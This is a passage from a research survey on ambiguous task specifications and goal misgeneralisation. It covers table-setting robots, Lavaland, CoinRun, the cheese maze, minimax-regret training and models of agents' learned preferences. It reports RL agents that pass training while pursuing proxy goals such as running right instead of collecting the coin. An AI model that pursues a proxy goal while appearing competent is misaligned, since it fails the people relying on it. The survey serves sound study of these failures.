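Shah and colleagues call the weighted average the minimum regret criterion, and they compare it with three others. Maximum coverage counts every formula equally. The "most likely" criterion uses only the most probable formula. The chance-constrained criterion adds formulas from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designer accepts.

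| Criterion | Plate, then fork | Fork first | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Maximum coverage | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

With the last two criteria, the robot has no reason to put the plate down first.

Minimum regret and maximum coverage agree here, but they can conflict if no trajectory satisfies every formula. In another example, an agent moves between the corners of a small map. Two formulas, with probabilities of 5% and 15%, each require a visit to a different corner and forbid a third corner. The remaining formula, with a probability of 80%, requires a visit to the third corner. An agent trained for maximum coverage visits the first two corners because this satisfies two of the three formulas, even though there is only a 20% chance that the teacher wanted either one. An agent trained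 for minimum regret goes to the third corner.

Coverage makes more sense when each formula is a separate requirement than when the formulas are competing guesses about a single requirement. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, a short early version of the work, Shah and Shah give the example of driving in a cramped parking garage. The car may be unable to obey every rule of the road, but it should still obey as many as it can.

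### Eight objects on a real table

The full task has eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so they have to be placed in that order, and the other five can be placed at any time. That leaves 6,720 valid orders. An earlier algorithm produced a probability distribution over 25 formulas from 30 demonstrations, and it assigned the true formula the fourth-highest probability.

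Shah and colleagues trained a policy for each of four versions of the reward and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations | Different orders tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Each policy also ran 20 times on a real robot arm. The most likely criterion led to eight violations and the others to none. The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, so a robot that planned with it alone got the stack wrong about half the time.

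With δ = 0.3, the robot used only the three most likely formulas, which did not include the true one, and still made just 13 errors. Presumably those three formulas together contained all the necessary ordering constraints. A robot that satisfies several wrong formulas can therefore behave correctly, as long as each requirement appears in at least one of them.

The minimum regret policy was less flexible, using fewer than a third of the valid orders, because it also obeyed constraints that the teacher never intended. This does no harm on an empty table, but it could matter if an unnecessary constraint ruled out the quickest order. Considering all 25 formulas also takes more computation. The table has 256 possible states, and keeping track of the formulas increases this to 774,400.

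### A reward that leaves out lava

A reward that a designer writes by hand can also fit several intentions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths where possible and keeping off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. The value of lava under her reward is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

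Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in the light of the environment she wrote it for. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, and let Φ̃ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. If her true weights are w, the model assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ̃).

This is the noisily rational model again, except that Alice is choosing among rewards she could write instead of trajectories. She is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes on the training maps. Bayes' rule then gives

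P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·Φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·Φ̃′) over every reward she could have written.

On a map without lava, the lava entry of Φ̃ is zero for every reward, so the robot gets no direct evidence about the lava weight from the written reward, as with the walled-off grey cells in the gridworld. It does get evidence about the dirt and grass weights, because a reward that favoured grass would have sent the robot across the lawns during testing, and Alice would probably have rejected it.

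Computing Z(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out the behaviour that each possible reward would produce. One of the paper's approximations replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over trajectories. The method then amounts to running Alice's reward on the training map, treating the result as β demonstrations, and applying Ziebart and colleagues' inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

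### Planning for the worst case

A robot may still enter the lava even if it treats the lava weight as uncertain. Suppose each dirt cell gives a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or 10. It can take a direct path over four dirt cells and one lava cell, or a detour over eight dirt cells.

| Path | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
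|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the direct path. With a linear reward, averaging over the possible weights gives the same plan as using the average weight, here zero, so the uncertainty makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights from the robot's belief and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

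ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·Φ(ξ).

In the small example, averaging was enough to make the table-setting robot careful because none of its formulas required the fork before the plate. If the robot had considered the two orders equally likely to be required, both would have had the same average, as with lava that might be good or bad.

Which option has the best worst-case score can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose a robot can go to a room at 20°C or one at 21°C, and the weight on each degree of warmth is either −1 or 2. If the designer measures temperature from 20°C, the cooler room scores 0 and the warmer one scores −1 at worst, so the robot picks the cooler room. If the designer measures from 21°C, the warmer room scores 0 and the cooler one scores −2 at worst, so the robot picks the warmer room.

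The robot therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three: the starting state, the average behaviour in training, and the other trajectories available. Average training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a path much like those in training. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory. The robot has only a limited sample of weights, and if it takes one worst case for the whole trajectory, a single set of weights has to represent the danger of every kind of terrain.

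### Tests in Lavaland

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The score was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. When the robot could identify each kind of terrain, the cautious version reliably avoided lava, while a robot that followed the written reward literally often touched it.

Another test gave the robot two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training. In the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Alice's reward could have been based on either sensor's readings, since both would have produced the same behaviour in training. The literal robot could enter the lava, but the cautious one went to a target that registered as such on both sensors. The table-setting robot had similarly chosen an order that satisfied both formulas.

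In a harder version, each cell's terrain was indicated only by 50 measurements, whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, the cautious robot did about as well as in the simple tests. All the robots did worse when a program first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward used only that classification. The program had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava cells as the target.

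The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the unknown cell in the table above were worth 10, the direct path would earn 6 points, but the robot would still take the detour and lose 8. Such a robot might achieve very little in an environment full of unfamiliar things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested asking the designer about the uncertain weights, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) later did. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined such questions with cautious planning in environments that kept introducing new features.

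The candidates must also include the true reward, or something close to it, for the method to work. If the robot received each terrain's colour as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. The experiments did not include human designers, and the model allows for random errors but not habitual ones.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Alice forgot something, but some tasks have no suitable reward even if the designer forgets nothing. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks can be expressed with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state.

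Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task. A designer can list the acceptable policies. She can also rank policies, for instance by placing standing still above walking into a fire, although neither reaches the goal. Or she can rank trajectories, which lets her account for how the agent reaches the goal and how long it takes. For each kind of definition, they prove that there are some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

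Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot lays two places, left and then right, and gives each a red or a blue napkin. The designer wants one napkin of each colour, in either order. The state records only which place the robot is laying. The rewards are a for red and b for blue on the left, and c for red and d for blue on the right.

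| Napkins | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | a + d | Yes |
| Blue left, red right | b + c | Yes |
| Both red | a + c | No |
| Both blue | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable tables therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are.

The problem disappears if the state also records the colour of the left napkin, because the designer can then reward a different colour on the right. Shah and colleagues' method adds this kind of information to the state automatically, by storing the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied.

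Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a given environment or proves that none exists. They applied it to tasks, each defined by a random set of acceptable policies, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

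They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if she thinks carefully about hazards such as lava.

More recent work adds memory to the reward in a form that is easy to put into words. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) lets a reward depend on the subtask the agent has just finished. A language model turns a person's instructions into code for the reward. In one simulated kitchen, the agent has to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between the two. An ordinary reward cannot depend on which item the agent carried last.

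Qian and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward, counting only those with which the agent still completed its task. Of the rewards with memory, 88% led to agents that followed the alternation rule perfectly, and none of the ordinary rewards did. An ordinary reward can be hard to write correctly even when it can express the instruction, as it could in another kitchen where the agent had to chop vegetables in a given order. Only 10% of the ordinary rewards worked there, compared with 93% of those that could refer to subtasks. To write an ordinary reward, the language model had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and it usually got this wrong.

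### How people write goals and rewards

People without training in AI also have to specify tasks, and researchers often assume that such people find goals easier to write than rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this assumption in *Goals vs. Rewards* with three simple tasks: a robot that carries a suitcase, an arm that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger.

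Fifteen people watched videos of the desired behaviour and then specified it in two ways, as a goal and as a reward. To specify the goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. To specify the reward, they filled in a grid with points for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for finishing while holding the suitcase. A specification counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was optimal for it.

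| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show which facts become false | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, not for actions | 67% | 67% |

The most common mistake in specifying goals was to include a condition that was true during the task but not at the end. In one task the robot picks up a suitcase and later puts it down, and people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal. They were describing a procedure, but they could enter only a final state in the form. They seem to have meant that the robot should hold the suitcase at some point and put it down afterwards, which a temporal formula could express. However, Rani and colleagues did not test formulas, and people may find them harder to write.

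People preferred specifying goals to specifying rewards, although goals had no clear advantage in accuracy. Specifying a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 seconds for a reward, and people rated the workload 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards on a 20-point scale. A separate group predicted behaviour from a given specification with over 90% accuracy for both forms. The groups were small, and the tasks were deterministic, with only six or seven facts each.

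Rani and colleagues call a specification underspecified if it allows any optimal trajectory besides the intended one, and overspecified if a shorter specification would also single out that trajectory. Participants overspecified more often than they underspecified. By this definition, a correct formula for the dinner table is severely underspecified, because it allows 6,720 orders. The definition suits an experiment with one target video, but a teacher who accepts many trajectories has no reason to rule any of them out.

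### Learning formulas from demonstrations

People do not have to write temporal formulas themselves. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a robot can learn a formula from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour, or get one from an explicit description. The description may be in ordinary language, which a program translates into a formula.

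Good examples alone leave a specification ambiguous, the same problem Ng and Russell found with rewards. A formula that every trajectory satisfies always fits the demonstrations, just as an all-zero reward makes every policy optimal. To rule out such a formula, a learner needs some reason to believe that the teacher was avoiding something.

In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) infer the constraint that a teacher was obeying from behaviour that the teacher could have chosen but did not. Their method is given the task reward and alternates between two steps. In one, a search program combines and modifies formulas to find one that all the demonstrations satisfy and that as many as possible of the agent's past trajectories violate. In the other, the agent learns to maximise reward while satisfying that formula, and its new trajectories go into the next search. If the agent finds a high-reward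 shortcut that never appears in the demonstrations, the search will tend to produce a formula that forbids it, even if the teacher had only overlooked the shortcut.

Many formulas can still fit, so the search favours short ones. In four simulated tasks, the learned formulas led to fewer violations than earlier methods did, and the agents earned about as much reward as the expert. Cho and colleagues also transferred a learned constraint to a real robot, which had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact.

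Demonstrations can also mislead because the recording is wrong. Suppose a teacher puts down the plate and then the fork, but the camera misses the plate at first, so the recording shows the fork first. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider every version of a recording that differs from it in at most k facts. They then look for the shortest formula that fits at least one version of each recording, apart from a small share of recordings that the designer allows to be wrong. With uncertain recordings, their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than methods that treated the recordings as exact. But this tolerance makes the demonstrations less informative. Even with k = 1, the method could treat the recording as wrong when the teacher really did put the fork down first.

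These two methods each return a single formula, so a robot that uses them has no record of the other formulas that fit the examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) instead keep every formula that fits the examples, up to a certain length. This can leave several million formulas, so they have a teacher label trajectories on which the remaining formulas disagree. For a delivery robot, one formula might require a delivery at some point after every pickup, while another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies only the first formula, so the teacher's label for it distinguishes between the two.

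The method identified all 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher who made no mistakes. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 further answers when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in simulated environments that allowed only some sequences. The second figure is lower partly because Roy and Huang count two formulas as equivalent if they differ only on sequences that cannot happen in the environment, such as two pickups in a row by a robot that can carry only one parcel.

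## Coins, cheese and coloured shapes: which goal a trained agent learns

A robot that stores several candidate goals can ask about them or plan around them. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce a list of candidate goals. If two goals earn the same reward in training, the agent may pursue either, even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants.

### A coin at the end of every level

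*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates as many new levels as training requires, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels. In all of them, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same moves. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. Consistently across ten training runs, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

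An agent that ignores the coin still touches it quite often, because the coin may lie in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained like this got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and their agent's score hardly changed, so the agent had not been steering towards the coin when it could see it.

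Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20% of the training levels. With random placement in only 2% of levels, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. The coin does not have to move far, either. Shah, Varma and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent could then find it anywhere in a level.

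The same remedy worked less well in a maze, where a mouse looked for cheese. In training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the mouse kept going to that corner after Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese. They then trained new agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. One plausible reason is that a mouse that goes to the corner first and then looks around still finds nearby cheese quickly, so it loses little reward.

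### More than one wrong goal

"Go to the right-hand end" is itself ambiguous. Every CoinRun level ends at a wall, so an agent that heads there could have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, which fits "move right".

These agents also have a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different proxy goals, although they had trained together on the same correct reward.

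A proxy goal can also be a step towards the intended goal. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

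The researchers expect agents to learn a proxy goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. The proxy may be easier because it depends on a simpler feature, such as a direction rather than the look of a coin, or because the agent achieves it more often, as with collecting keys.

### Competence without the intended goal

These failures are examples of goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues define by two conditions: in a new environment, the agent earns little of the intended reward, and its behaviour still looks goal-directed. To make the second condition precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory ξ. Either the agent is pursuing some reward R, or it is following some fixed rule d that has no goal. The probabilities of the trajectory under the two explanations are

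p_goal(ξ) = Σ P(ξ | R)·P(R) and p_rule(ξ) = Σ P(ξ | d)·P(d),

where the sums run over all the rewards and all the rules under consideration. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first probability is larger. P(ξ | R) can come from the noisily rational model.

Researchers checked the definition of goal-directedness on scripted paths in a small gridworld. One path headed straight for the place where the goal had been in training, and its calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999. Another wandered at random until it met a memorised route, and its probability was 0.07. In bigger environments the sums become too large to compute, so researchers usually have to rely on tests such as the passable wall.

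Shah, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, if necessary after a little extra training. Otherwise, the failure could be due to a lack of skill. Their definition does not require the network to contain a representation of a goal.

One of their examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes between attempts. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can observe the reward it has just received. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then introduced a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past obstacles from one penalty to the next, and did far worse than a policy that moved randomly. It had enough information to notice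 the mistake, but following the partner had always worked in training. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of skill that lost less reward than following the wrong partner.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

The experiments with moved coins suggest that how often the proxy goal fails in training affects which goal the agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this effect in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let θ be a level and V(π; θ) the average return of policy π in that level, measured by the intended reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

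A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing by more than C if some policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal has

V(π; θ) < max V(π′; θ) − C,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. A maze with cheese in the corner does not distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". A maze with the cheese elsewhere usually does, because a mouse could sit in the corner and get nothing. If walls surround the cheese completely, the level is non-distinguishing again, since no policy can reach it.

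Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share after training, and suppose that all the other levels are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so the theory counts it as successful if the policy's average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, then some policy π satisfies both

V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

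and

V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC,

while remaining optimal for the proxy goal. In words, an agent can pass training and still pursue the wrong goal. The proof is short. The agent pursues the proxy goal everywhere, which costs it nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α.

Suppose one maze in 10,000 has its cheese away from the corner, and training stops once the policy is within 0.001 of the best return. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 on average, so it meets this criterion. It would still meet it if such mazes were ten times as common. If the cheese is later always somewhere else and the best policy would earn 0.9, a mouse that stays in the corner earns 0.9 less. The theorem shows that such a policy can meet the criterion, but not whether training will find it.

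### Measuring an agent by its worst level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible return in a level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The aim is then to find the policy whose largest regret, over all possible levels, is as small as possible. This is the minimax regret objective. The second theorem is that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value, then

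V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(π′; deployment) − ε

for every possible mix of levels in deployment.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. An ideal policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels. In the example, the mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0.9 in a single maze, which is 900 times the tolerance, so it is ruled out however rare such mazes are.

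The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything. Some levels may then cause regret that no policy can avoid, and a policy can meet the objective even if its regret on other levels is just as high.

Regret compares the agent's return with the best return possible in the same level. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns zero, so regret is zero too. Maximising the return in the worst level would be a simpler objective, but an adversary that looked for low returns could keep choosing such mazes, from which the mouse would learn nothing about cheese. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robot needed a reference point for a similar reason.

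### Training against an adversary

To apply the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training levels. The ordinary method, domain randomisation, draws them from a fixed mix. In robust prioritised level replay, an adversary samples levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for the agent to train on. As the agent gets better at a level, its regret there falls and another level takes that level's place. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

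Nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance. If the mouse always goes to the corner, mazes with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary keeps them and the mouse trains on them more and more often.

But regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. One version of the adversary uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. Another uses the true maximum, which a separate program finds by solving the maze. The second version shows what better estimates could achieve, but few real tasks have such a program.

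The researchers tested the methods in three kinds of maze, where between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training levels were distinguishing levels. They also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Proxy goal | Ordinary training | Training against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | Needed about 10% distinguishing levels | Every version succeeded with 1%, and some with fewer |
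| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Succeeded from about 1% | Succeeded with smaller shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | Needed about 10% | Depended on the regret estimate |

The strongest combination, ACCEL with the true maximum, was highly robust in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. With each of the other versions, the agent learned the proxy goal when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold.

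The clearest failure was in the maze with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best return. A distinguishing level had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent seldom got a high return in it by luck. Its best return so far was therefore too low, which made the regret estimate too small, and the adversary did not favour these levels. ACCEL can change levels more freely than the simpler adversary, which seems to have made the problem worse.

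When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries could not find any. Level replay can only repeat levels it has sampled, and in the main experiments ACCEL's changes to levels never moved the cheese. When the researchers allowed changes that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original mix contained none.

Six of the nine layers in the agent's input were identical maps of the dish, and only one showed the cheese. The researchers added the copies to encourage the agent to learn the proxy goal, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would choose the dish without them. The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needs ranges from 2% or less in CoinRun to about 10% with cheese in the corner, so a designer with a new task could not look up a safe figure.

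### Rare levels need a correct reward

The first of the method's two assumptions is that training can include distinguishing levels. This is easy with a maze generator that can put cheese anywhere. If the generator put cheese only in corners, the second theorem would still be true, but it would cover only mazes with cheese in corners.

The second assumption is that the reward is right in those levels. In Larian and colleagues' method, a teacher chooses environments to convey a reward that the learner does not know, whereas here the correct reward is available in every level and the adversary only has to choose the levels. Suppose instead that Alice wrote her robot's reward without thinking of lava, that the reward happened to give lava a high value, and that an adversary could add lava to the training maps. A robot that avoided the lava would then have high regret under the written reward,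 and the adversary would train it to drive in.

So the method can correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal from the right reward, but it can make matters worse if the reward is wrong in unusual cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that later methods could treat the reward as uncertain there.

### A red cross is both red and a cross

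The theory shows when a wrong goal can survive training, but not which of the surviving goals an agent will adopt. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using agents that had to reach a coloured shape in a small maze. If the shape is always a red cross, the agent could be learning to seek red things, crosses, red crosses, or any object. Each maze contained only one object, so nothing in training separated these goals.

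The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), giving 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy further, with a different one of the eight red or black objects as its new goal. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes. The 24 resulting objects form 276 pairs, and each pair was a separate test environment. Every agent made 100 attempts in each environment, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

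Each agent's choices were surprisingly close to a single ranking of the objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict choices from the scores. If the scores rank a blue cross above a green ring and the green ring above a black plus, they must also rank the blue cross above the black plus. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted its choices in the rest. The object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. This average covers 298 agents, including 190 from a later part of the study, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

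Each agent acted much as if it had a fixed ranking of the objects, and the rankings followed patterns. Their choices could have been erratic or contradictory, because the agents had never had to choose between two objects in training.

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But the cross was the strongest feature and the diamond was much weaker, so an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

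An earlier experiment had given the opposite result. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. They used a different network and different pictures, and tested only this pair. The diamond results show that even with a single network, the preference can depend on which shape competes with which colour, so neither study supports a general rule that agents prefer shape or colour.

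### Early goals persist

After the second stage of training, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal, even if the second goal had neither.

If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature became stronger and its preference for the new feature grew less. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses could rely on the shape it already valued and had little reason to learn about the colour. As a result, reversing the order of two goals with a common feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

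### A model that predicts the preferences

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their model describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with 1 for the two features the object has and 0 for the rest. The value of an object is

v = φ·Sw.

The vector w contains ten numbers that change during training. S is a fixed table, the same for all agents, which determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. If an agent can reach objects a and b, the model gives the probability that it goes to a as

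e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model simulates training on these ten numbers instead of the agent's real network, which has 4.8 million parameters. It adjusts w in small steps that make the simulated agent more likely to reach its training goal. A second term, with strength τ, favours some randomness and stops the goal's value from growing for ever. Without a second object in the maze, the process ends when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.70, so the goal's final value is 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time when it is the only object.

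Training on a goal φ also changes the value of every other object φ′, by

(φ′·Kφ / φ·Kφ) · (1/τ − v),

where K = SSᵀ and v is the value of the goal before training. The second factor is the value that the goal still has to gain. The first measures how similar the other object is to the goal. K works as a table of similarities, and its diagonal shows the strength of each feature: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus and for ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black.

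With these fitted numbers, training on a red cross adds 67% of the new value to "cross" and 33% to "red". For a red diamond, 44% goes to "diamond" and 56% to "red", which matches the exception above. If an agent trained on a red cross is then offered a blue cross and a red ring, the formulas predict that it will reach the cross 58% of the time, the ring 9% and neither 33%.

They also explain why early goals persist. In an untrained agent, a black cross has a value of −1.21, because the fitted model starts with a slight tendency to pursue nothing. Training on it from scratch adds 2.65, of which "black" gets 0.34. If the agent has already trained on a red cross, a black cross starts at 0.73, because "cross" is already valuable. Training on the black cross then adds only 0.71, of which "black" gets 0.09. "Red" keeps its value, because nothing in the second stage penalises it. The model therefore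 predicts that this agent will still choose a red ring over a black one in about 65% of the attempts in which it reaches either, although its most recent goal was black.

Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler ones. The error in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and zero would be perfect.

| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
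| Nothing (all three outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 |
| The last training goal only | 0.204 |
| All training goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| All training goals in order (the full model) | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The first goal clearly matters, since leaving it out makes the predictions much worse. Either the order matters much less on average than the comparison of reversed goals might suggest, or the model does not yet capture its effect well. The last row shows the best that any set of fixed scores could do, but it requires testing each agent first and uses 7,152 fitted numbers, while the full model uses 57 for all 298 agents.

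The full model also did well on agents it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal guesses. This is the strongest evidence that the choice among goals consistent with training is systematic. It may be possible to predict which of two goals an agent will favour even when both earn the same reward in training.

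### What small mazes can show about larger systems

The first theorem applies to networks of any size and to levels of any appearance. If a large system trains on situations that almost never distinguish two goals, its training score cannot rule out that it learned the wrong one. But the theorem shows only that the system could have learned the wrong goal. Estimating the risk for a particular system would require knowing how rare the distinguishing situations are and which goal the network learns more easily.

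The experiments do not show how common the problem is either. Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. They did not set out to create the failure in the agent that followed its partner, so that example is better evidence that the problem can arise by accident, but it is a single case.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that their method will improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing levels where the agent fails. So far the evidence comes from mazes with 13 cells on each side, where a simple program can calculate the best return. They also warn that methods that make an agent more capable in new situations without correcting its goal could do more harm, since the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

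Brown and Young want to understand how successive stages of training shape the values of the most advanced AI systems, which also train in several stages. Their agents shared one network design and one learning algorithm, went through at most two stages, and trained only once on each sequence of goals. The preference for shapes probably comes from the type of network, since earlier research found the same tendency in image classifiers of this type. The persistence of early goals may be more general, because it agrees with other studies of networks that learn one task after another.

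Brown and Young built the model's objects from ten known features, so they could list everything an agent might come to value, apart from accidents such as a preference for one side of the maze. That advantage would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. For a language model, somebody would first have to work out which features of an answer correspond to "red" and "cross".

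## Language models trained on answers that fit more than one aim

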